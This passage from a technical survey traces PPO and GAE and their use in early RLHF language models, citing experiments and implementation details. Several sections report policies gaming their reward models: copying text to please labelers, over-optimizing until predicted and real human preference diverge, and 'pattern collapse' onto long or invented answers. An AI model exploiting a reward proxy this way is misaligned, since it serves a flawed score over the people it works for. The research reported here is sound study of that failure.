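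Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They ran each setting three times per task, for a million steps each time, changing only the random seed. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped ratio | $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.82 |
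| Clipped ratio | $\epsilon=0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | Best of four coefficients | 0.72 |
| Clipped ratio | $\epsilon=0.3$ | 0.70 |
| None | – | −0.39 |

The negative score comes largely from one task, HalfCheetah, where the unrestrained policy ended up much worse than random. The experiment is strong evidence for restraining the update somehow, but weaker evidence for choosing clipping over a penalty, since clipping at 0.3 did worse than the best penalties and the paper gives no error bars.

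### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO needs an estimated advantage for every action. It usually gets one from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed and tested with TRPO. The building block is the critic's error at one step, the reward plus the change in predicted value:

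$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The sum equals a weighted average of all $k$-step advantage estimates of the kind A2C uses, with weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ on the $k$-step estimate. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the average relies on the critic.

- At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains. Its variance is low, but any error in the critic biases the gradient.
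- At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add no bias, but the noise of every later action and reward enters the estimate.

Suppose an episode has three steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, $\gamma=1$, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 before the three actions. The errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The first action's advantage is 0.1 at $\lambda=0$, 0.5 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.475 at the common setting $\lambda=0.95$.

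Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ discount the future. A $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, while a $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only when the critic is wrong. Together they give little weight to effects delayed by much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, which is about 17 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$. In a long text with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the final score has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier, so the training signal for early tokens comes mostly from the critic's predictions.

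Intermediate values of $\lambda$ worked best in the 2015 experiments. The best $\lambda$ was between 0.92 and 0.99 on a pole-balancing task (21 seeds) and between 0.96 and 0.99 on a biped walking task (nine runs). At $\lambda=0$ the bias was prohibitive. When the biped had to stand up from the floor, however, 0.96 and 1 gave roughly the same results.

### The complete algorithm

One iteration of PPO has four steps.

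1. $N$ copies of the environment run the current policy for $T$ steps each.
2. The algorithm computes $\hat A_t$ for every step with the current critic, cutting off the GAE sum at the end of each stretch.
3. It shuffles the $NT$ steps, divides them into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each one, to increase
$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-c_v\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}})^2\big]+c_e\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]$$
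4. After $K$ passes over the data it discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

The middle term trains the critic. Its target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is an estimated return, for example $\hat A_t$ plus the critic's prediction from before the update. The last term is the entropy bonus also used in A2C.

On the MuJoCo tasks, Schulman and colleagues made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps in minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch, compared with one in TRPO. They used separate networks for the policy and critic, and no entropy bonus. On Atari, they ran eight copies of a game for 128 steps each and made three passes over the batch in minibatches of 256, for a total of 12 gradient steps. The clipping parameter $\epsilon$ started at 0.1 on Atari and fell linearly to zero along with the learning rate.

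### Results against TRPO and A2C

PPO beat TRPO, A2C and three other methods on almost all the MuJoCo tasks in the 2017 paper. The paper shows these results only as learning curves. The clipping parameter, $\epsilon=0.2$, came from a search on tasks from the same suite, though the competing implementations were also tuned.

The paper compares PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games, with three runs each. ACER is an actor-critic method that also learns from stored play. The Atari experiments do not include TRPO.

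| Measure | A2C wins | ACER wins | PPO wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO learned fastest on most games, but ACER more often had the best final policy. PPO improved greatly on A2C in some games that A2C had hardly learned. On Enduro, PPO averaged 758 points, while A2C and ACER both scored 0. On Breakout, A2C scored slightly higher than PPO, 303 to 275.

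PPO's scores were only part of its appeal. It took a few lines of changes to an ordinary policy-gradient program, used standard optimizers and allowed a shared network for policy and critic. It also got more learning out of each batch, which is valuable wherever collecting data is expensive. PPO avoids the constrained problem that, according to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), makes TRPO hard to apply at large scale. OpenAI made PPO its default reinforcement-learning algorithm, and by 2020 it was probably the most common on-policy method anywhere, in the judgment of Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*

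### Seeds, network sizes and codebases

Two months after the PPO paper, Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) how unreliable such comparisons were. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a t-test gave $p=0.0016$, as if they came from different algorithms. The PPO paper had used three seeds per task. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement-learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five or fewer seeds.

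PPO was very sensitive to the size of the policy network. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper, averaged over five runs. With layers of 400 and 300 units and the other settings unchanged, it scored −1,180 and 61. The average KL divergence of an update was about 33 times higher with the large network, which is evidence that a clipping range does not determine how much the policy changes. TRPO, which limits the divergence explicitly, scored about the same on Hopper with either network. Henderson and colleagues suggested that the larger network might need a different clipping range or learning rate.

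Three implementations of TRPO, run with the same hyperparameters, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The highest score came from the original TRPO code, and the lowest came from the OpenAI code that the PPO paper had used for its TRPO baseline. PPO's advantage over TRPO therefore depends on the TRPO implementation. PPO's score of 2,201 is more than ten times the lowest TRPO average but within the noise of the highest.

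In a separate comparison of four algorithms on four tasks, TRPO and PPO had the narrowest confidence intervals, which suggests that PPO is not unusually erratic. TRPO had a higher average than PPO on three tasks, and PPO had the higher average on HalfCheetah.

### Code-level changes

Engstrom and colleagues asked how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from PPO as published and how much from its code. They found nine additions in OpenAI's implementation that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. Some are simple precautions, such as capping extreme rewards and limiting the length of the gradient. They had enough computing power to test four of them in every combination:

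- Value clipping limits what the critic can gain from moving a prediction more than $\epsilon$ away from its previous value.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
- A special initialization starts the network with orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer.
- Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate as training goes on.

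For each of the 16 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents on Walker2d and five on Humanoid. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and agents needed all three to reach the highest scores. Their summary does not list value clipping as having a significant effect.

They then ran TRPO and PPO with and without the additions to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions. Each reported reward is an average over at least 80 agents.

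| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

PPO with the additions is usually compared to TRPO without them, and it leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the additions, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both have them, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper but trails by 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from code that works equally well with TRPO.

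In this comparison, PPO kept its standard additions, while TRPO used the best combination found by a search, plus a schedule for its KL limit. This extra tuning may explain part of TRPO's lead on Humanoid.

### A sweep over design choices

Andrychowicz and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Agents barely learned when every choice was sampled at random, so the researchers varied one group of related choices at a time, always together with the learning rate, and kept the rest close to the settings of OpenAI's PPO code. They ran each configuration with three seeds. They compared the options for each choice by their 95th percentile scores, roughly the best score a user could expect from 20 random configurations.

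Some of the choices that most affected performance rarely appeared in papers. Making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller at the start raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. The smaller weights make the agent's first actions nearly independent of its observations. Normalizing the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks and clearly harmful on Walker2d, for reasons the team could not explain.

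Making several passes over each batch of data was essential for learning from few samples, but PPO computes advantages only once per batch, so they go out of date as the critic changes. Recomputing them before each pass worked best of the variants tested. For GAE, $\lambda=0.9$ worked well in every task tested.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping made results worse at every threshold. Annealing the learning rate, which Engstrom and colleagues had found important, brought only small gains except on the Ant task, where the gain was 15%. The findings on annealing may differ because Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged rewards over all of training, which gives less weight to late improvements.

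According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Huang and colleagues in 2022 catalogued 37 implementation details necessary to reproduce PPO's results on Atari.

### Evidence on the clipping rule itself

Engstrom and colleagues tested clipping by switching it off and searching for the best code-level additions and learning rates. Without clipping, PPO scored 831 on Humanoid, compared with 806 for standard PPO, and 2,371 on Hopper, compared with 2,513. The confidence intervals overlap on both tasks. On Walker2d, it scored 2,867 compared with 3,292, and the intervals are well apart. The 2026 survey's claim that PPO performs indistinguishably with clipping disabled is therefore too strong.

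These results seem to contradict the 2017 paper, where removing the clip led to a score of −0.39, but different learning rates may explain the discrepancy. Schulman and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0003 when they removed the clip. In their search, Engstrom and colleagues settled on rates between 0.00002 and 0.00007 for the unclipped version, 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO on the same tasks. A low learning rate also keeps the policy close to the old one, so clipping may mainly serve to make larger steps safe. No experiment in either paper isolates this effect, because the 2020 study also chose the additions to the unclipped version separately.

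Andrychowicz and colleagues compared PPO's loss with five others, using 2,000 random configurations per task. PPO did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. With the best settings for each loss, PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which caps the importance ratio but does not otherwise limit policy changes, did worst on all five. Clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 were reasonable on every task, though 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some. The experiments used small networks and continuous actions, so the preferred range may not apply to text.

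The comparison also favors PPO somewhat, because the remaining settings came from a PPO implementation. It included neither TRPO nor a loss with uncapped importance weights. The results are good evidence for limiting how far a policy moves while reusing data, but they cannot show that clipping is the best way to limit it.

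## PPO and A2C in the first RLHF language models (2019–2022)

By 2019 PPO had proved effective on small networks trained from scratch. To fine-tune pretrained language models with it, OpenAI's researchers kept the clipped objective but added a reference model and a KL penalty, dropped discounting, and eventually gave the critic its own network. DeepMind trained its first RLHF language models with A2C instead.

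### One training step through four networks

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their starting point was a supervised model, a pretrained network that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. PPO training then needed four networks of the same size:

| Network | Starting parameters | Changes during PPO | Output |
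|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised model | Yes | Next-token probabilities |
| Critic | Reward model | Yes | Expected reward from each partial response |
| Reward model | Supervised model, then trained on human comparisons | No | One score for a finished response |
| Reference model | Supervised model | No | Next-token probabilities |

A training step uses them in the following order.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, and the program stores the log-probability of every token.
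2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns a score.
3. The reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens. As *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes, the KL penalty applies at each token, so the reward for token $t$ is
$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$
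4. The critic predicts the expected reward before each token, and GAE turns rewards and predictions into advantages.
5. The policy and the critic take gradient steps on the batch. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over it before sampling new responses.

Take a response of three tokens with a score of 1, $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$:

| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Reward | Critic's prediction before the token | Critic's error $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
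|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.415 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.150 |

The rewards add up to 0.94, the score minus the penalty for the whole response. The critic had predicted 0.5, so the update makes all three tokens more probable, including the third, which had the largest penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues also dropped discounting. With the $\gamma=0.99$ common in control tasks, the first token of a 48-token summary would receive only 62% of the final score. Discounting would also favor shorter summaries when the expected score is positive and longer ones when it is negative.

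Ziegler and colleagues had let the policy and critic share a network, but Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own. They found that in a shared network, the critic's updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, and they tested the effect of separating the two in an ablation.

Separating the networks takes a lot of memory. A 6.7-billion-parameter model occupies 27 GB in 32-bit numbers. Training the policy and critic also requires storing gradients and the Adam optimizer's two running averages, which brings each of these networks to 107 GB. With the two frozen networks, the total is about 268 GB, not counting intermediate results, compared with 107 GB for supervised training of the same model.

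### The adaptive KL controller

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues built the first of these systems by training the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two style tasks and two summarization tasks. In the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. They used the PPO implementation from OpenAI Baselines, a public code collection written for control tasks and games. Each run used 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, and made four passes over each batch. They chose the batch size and learning rate, set $\gamma=1$, and left the other PPO parameters at their defaults.

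The KL penalty needed more attention. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model. That made them hard to compare, because a policy that has moved further usually earns a higher reward and writes less natural text. For the style tasks, the team therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

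$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target divergence is 8 and the measured divergence is 12. The relative error is $(12-8)/8=0.5$, which the controller clips to 0.2, so the coefficient $\beta$ rises by 2%, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. If the divergence stays that high, $\beta$ doubles after 35 updates. At a measured divergence of 7, the error is −0.125, which is inside the clipping range, and $\beta$ falls by 1.25%.

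PPO's adaptive KL penalty doubles or halves its coefficient in a single step. The controller in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) changes its coefficient gradually, based on the policy's distance from the frozen reference model, a distance that accumulates over the whole run.

The divergence targets were 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for the cheerful continuations and 6 for the descriptive ones. Ten nats over 24 tokens is 0.42 per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 1.5 times the probability the reference model did. For summarization the team kept $\beta$ fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

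The KL penalty was necessary to keep the text coherent. Without it, a policy trained with a sentiment classifier as the reward produced word strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus gave similar gibberish, because the bonus rewards variety of any kind, not just the kinds found in real text that the reference model favors.

A coding error demonstrated the same point. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write fluent text of that kind while the team slept.

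### Preference rates and copying in the 2019 experiments

On the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy that labelers preferred to the original model in 88% of contexts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. For sentiment, they also preferred it to a policy trained on the sentiment classifier in 77% of contexts. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made no clear difference.

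The summarization experiments used 60,000 labels and produced odd results. The percentages below are the share of articles for which a majority of three labelers preferred the RLHF policy. The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts, and CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles.

| RLHF policy compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
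| Supervised model with RLHF added | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the text. It had learned to copy, probably instead of learning to summarize. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. It copied selectively, reproducing the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts but of only 0.2% of the posts that began with a greeting or a similar preamble.

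Copying also made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the policy's summaries were accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for the version that started from the supervised model, which paraphrased more. The labelers' instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler who mainly checks for copying can work quickly. PPO had found summaries that the reward model scored highly, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor.

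They also estimated the best reward attainable at each divergence, using the sentiment classifier as a known reward and a 124-million-parameter policy. PPO was still well below this estimate after 2 million episodes, the length of the main runs. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall was largely due to stopping early.

In these experiments people labeled new samples while the policy trained. On TL;DR, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed set of labels for 64% of articles according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. The two policies were about equal on the style tasks. Continuous labeling made the software complicated and hid poor labeling until runs had finished, so the team recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs.

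### Summaries that people preferred for better reasons

Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice. They trained their labelers closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used 1 million episodes for PPO, with $\lambda=0.95$ and a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. The PPO learning rates came from "small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation from model size, while those for the supervised models came from a search over at least seven values. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, which may explain the smaller search for PPO.

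Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The larger policy did better still, and labelers preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for their greater length. The comparison shows the value of the whole method, but not how much came from human feedback and how much from reinforcement learning, because the team could not afford a supervised baseline with an equal amount of new human demonstrations.

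The same paper measured over-optimization in text. The team trained policies against an earlier reward model, using a range of penalty coefficients, and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved them. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while the real preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Quality also fell when the team selected the best of many samples by ROUGE, which automatically measures word overlap with a reference summary, once the selection became strong enough, so the failure does not depend on PPO's gradient.

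### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

OpenAI next moved from one task to a broad range of written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from human comparisons of responses to these instructions. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

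The main algorithmic addition was a second source of gradient. Training on instructions had made the model worse at some public language benchmarks, and the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining into PPO to repair this, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The combined objective, called PPO-ptx, is

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]+c_{\text{pre}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

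Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, as in the 2019 work. The last term raises the probability of texts $z$ drawn from the pretraining data, and setting $c_{\text{pre}}=0$ leaves only PPO with a KL penalty. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts contain few translation or quiz tasks, changes in how the model handles such tasks can go entirely unpenalized. The pretraining data covers a much wider range of text. Versions with and without the pretraining term both clearly beat GPT-3 in human evaluations, so the preference gains did not depend on the term, which served to repair side effects.

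Anthropic also used PPO in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new comparisons, a middle ground between the continuous labeling of 2019 and training on a fixed dataset. They reported that RLHF improved performance on almost all the language benchmarks they ran, whereas OpenAI had seen regressions.

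They also found that the reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If a run gains 1 point of reward at a divergence of 4 nats, it should need about 16 nats to gain 2 points. One would expect this near the starting point from the mathematics of TRPO, because a small parameter change raises the reward in proportion to its size and the divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The divergence is therefore a useful measure of how hard a policy has been optimized against the reward model, but it does not measure whether people still agree with the reward model's score.

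### DeepMind's A2C models

GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained it with synchronous A2C (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). They gave no argument for A2C over PPO and wrote that they followed the setup of an earlier project by Perez and colleagues.

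Six months later, a team with some of the same members introduced Sparrow, a dialogue model with 70 billion parameters. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did explain their choice of algorithm. They had tried V-MPO, a more elaborate on-policy algorithm that limits the divergence of each update, and found that it took more computation without significantly improving performance. They did not report testing PPO.

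A2C was simpler in GopherCite and Sparrow than on Atari because it did not need five-step returns. The critic predicts the final reward from every token and training uses the complete response, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Glaese and colleagues noted that this is equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline. It also corresponds to GAE at $\lambda=1$.

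Both teams put the KL penalty in the loss, where it compares the full next-token distributions of the policy and the starting model. In Sparrow, this penalty replaced A2C's usual entropy bonus. Like OpenAI's researchers, both teams wanted to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response.

Memory was a bigger constraint for DeepMind because its models were so large. In GopherCite, Menick and colleagues froze the first 48 of 80 layers and let the policy and critic share parameters, with a small network on top to predict the reward. Sparrow froze 64 layers and shared them across five models: the policy with its critic, the reference model and three reward models. Stiennon and colleagues had separated the critic to protect the policy. Freezing most layers gives some of the same protection, since critic updates cannot change the frozen layers, though neither DeepMind team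 tested it for that purpose.

GopherCite's training run was short, with 520 updates and 16,640 episodes by the paper's count, less than a hundredth of the number in the 2019 PPO runs. Raters judged whether answers were plausible and supported by their quotation:

| Model | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one sample | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| A2C, one sample | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 samples by reward model | 80.0% | 57.9% |
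| A2C, best of several samples by reward model | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Natural Questions consists of questions with short factual answers, while ELI5 questions call for explanations. A2C improved the score of a single sample by about ten points on both, although the 90% intervals are around ±7 points, with roughly 120 questions per dataset. Selecting from many samples helped more, and the best result on Natural Questions came without reinforcement learning. However, selection requires generating extra samples for every question, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning doesn't need them.

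Sparrow worked best when it combined A2C training with selection among eight samples. Raters preferred this version to the alternatives, and it broke DeepMind's rules of conduct in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Sparrow drew its tokens only from the most probable part of the distribution, which made the samples slightly off-policy. Glaese and colleagues did not correct for this, but training was still stable enough to produce these results.

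### Why OpenAI's models used PPO

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Menick and colleagues | Glaese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy, parameters | 774 million | 6.7 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | A2C | A2C |
| Critic | Shared with policy | Separate | Shared with policy | Shared with policy |
| KL penalty | In the reward | In the reward | In the loss | In the loss |

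The choice of algorithm seems to have depended more on the laboratory and its existing code than on findings about language models. Neither of OpenAI's first two papers compared PPO with another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ziegler and colleagues used code and default settings from control tasks, at a laboratory where PPO was already the standard. Three of them, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2017 experiments with A2C and TRPO, so they knew that learning from human feedback did not require PPO. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper, which used PPO, and both DeepMind papers that used A2C.

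PPO was still a reasonable choice because reusing each batch reduces the need for slow text generation. But the two algorithms were more similar in practice than their names suggest. In the 2019 setup, PPO made four passes over each batch, with one gradient step per pass. Given the same advantages, PPO's first policy gradient is identical to A2C's, so clipping could matter only in the other three steps. Nobody published a test of whether those three steps improved the final model or only reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same result.

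The KL penalty and separate critic that OpenAI's researchers added for language have better support. Text degenerated without the penalty, and the critic addressed a problem the researchers had observed. DeepMind's results show that A2C, a simpler update, could also train very large models, but the tasks, base models and reward models differ too much to rank it against PPO.

Later researchers reused earlier settings along with the algorithm. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes an alternative to PPO, ran its PPO baseline on TL;DR with the same discount factor, $\lambda$, number of passes and KL coefficient that Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* took its settings from the PPO defaults of TRL, an open-source training library. Reusing settings makes results easier to compare, but it also makes agreement among papers on a value such as $\lambda=0.95$ weak evidence that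 the value is best for text.

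## Why PPO became known as hard to tune (2022–2024)

When researchers outside the first RLHF laboratories tried to train their own models, many runs failed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) called PPO complex, unstable and sensitive to its settings, and said the cost of trial and error discouraged researchers from attempting RLHF. The complaints behind PPO's reputation were that training can go wrong partway through a run, that small differences in settings or code can change the result, and that each attempt takes a lot of memory and computation.

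### Pattern collapse

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of Meta's LLaMA on a million instructions, then trained it with an ordinary PPO implementation on prompts from a set of 28,000. The reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but the higher-scoring responses were no better in evaluations by people and GPT-4. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the team called pattern collapse.

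The reward models had errors that a policy could exploit. In the Chinese test set, the responses that the reward model overrated most were longer than the ones people preferred, and some contained invented facts. The English reward model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information.

Pattern collapse is a form of over-optimization, like the one Stiennon and colleagues had measured in summaries. It is a different failure from a run in which the reward falls. PPO did raise the reward, so a more efficient optimizer might only have reached the bad patterns sooner.

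The reward and the losses looked healthy even when quality fell, so Zheng and colleagues searched for measurements that did change. One was perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to an even choice among three tokens at each step. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert adds several checks on the optimizer.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely meaning | Source |
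|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | Sharp rise | The policy writes text unlike what the reward model learned from | Zheng and colleagues, Lambert |
| Response length | Responses become uniformly longer | The policy exploits a preference for length | Zheng and colleagues |
| Perplexity | Fall | The policy repeats fixed patterns | Zheng and colleagues |
| Distribution of rewards | Long tail | Some responses get abnormal scores | Zheng and colleagues |
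| Share of tokens clipped | Above 50% | The policy is changing too fast | Lambert |
| Critic's loss | No decrease | The critic is not learning | Lambert |

A clipped share of zero can also indicate a bug, but it is normal when training takes only one gradient step per batch.

### Tests of individual changes and the PPO-max recipe

Zheng and colleagues tested common additions to PPO one group at a time, mostly on a subset of their Chinese data.

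| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear effect |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | Stable for a time, with signs of collapse in longer training |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar to the same treatment of rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty on each token | Lasting stability |
| Entropy bonus | Stable only with careful tuning |
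| Different ranges for PPO's ratio clipping | Little effect |
| Starting the critic from the supervised model instead of the reward model | Similar final results |
| Training the critic before the policy | Steadier early training |
| Starting the policy from a model without supervised fine-tuning | Failure, with badly damaged language |

The entropy bonus is the clearest case of sensitivity. The team had to clip it to stop the policy from raising entropy without limit, and changing the clipping threshold by 10% made training collapse.

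The KL penalty mattered more than PPO's clipping because it grows as changes accumulate across batches, while clipping limits only the change within one batch. If each batch raises a token's probability by 5%, no update comes near the usual clipping limit of 20%, but after 30 batches the token is 4.3 times as likely as at the start.

Bai and colleagues had found that the KL penalty had little effect, but they used a coefficient of 0.001. At a divergence of 20 nats, that coefficient subtracts 0.02 points from the reward, while the 0.05 in Zheng and colleagues' main test subtracts a full point, so the two results are compatible. Smaller coefficients gave higher rewards but let the model move further from the original, so keeping training stable meant accepting a lower measured reward.

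Reward scaling had been important in Engstrom and colleagues' control tasks but made no clear difference here. Some changes also interfered with each other, particularly those to the advantages and the critic's loss, and Zheng and colleagues advised against piling them up. Their final recipe, PPO-max, works as follows:

- It normalizes and clips rewards using their historical mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty.
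- It starts the critic from the reward model and trains it before the policy begins to change.
- It clips the length of the gradient and the critic's loss.
- It keeps only a small store of sampled responses, so the training data stay recent.
- It adds the pretraining loss from InstructGPT to limit the loss of general abilities.

PPO-max trained stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time; the rest were ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results show that RLHF with PPO-max improved on supervised training, but they do not compare PPO-max with ordinary PPO. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had aimed for stability more than final quality.

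### Code that changes the result

Attempts to reproduce a published PPO result can fail even with the published settings. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarization system from scratch. They trained openly released Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They documented 25 implementation details, several of which can ruin training without causing an error message.

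Dropout distorts PPO's importance ratio, because two passes over the same text with different units switched off give different probabilities. Suppose a token's probability is 0.20 when the response is sampled and 0.25 when it is recomputed before any update. The ratio is 1.25, although the policy has not changed. With a clipping limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, the token gets no gradient. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable, since even two identical models would appear to differ. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off at every stage.

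Padding causes a less obvious problem. Programs pad short responses so that all sequences in a batch have the same length, and many reuse the end marker as the padding token. Supervised training ignores padding, so in those programs it also ignores the real end marker, and the model does not learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token to avoid this.

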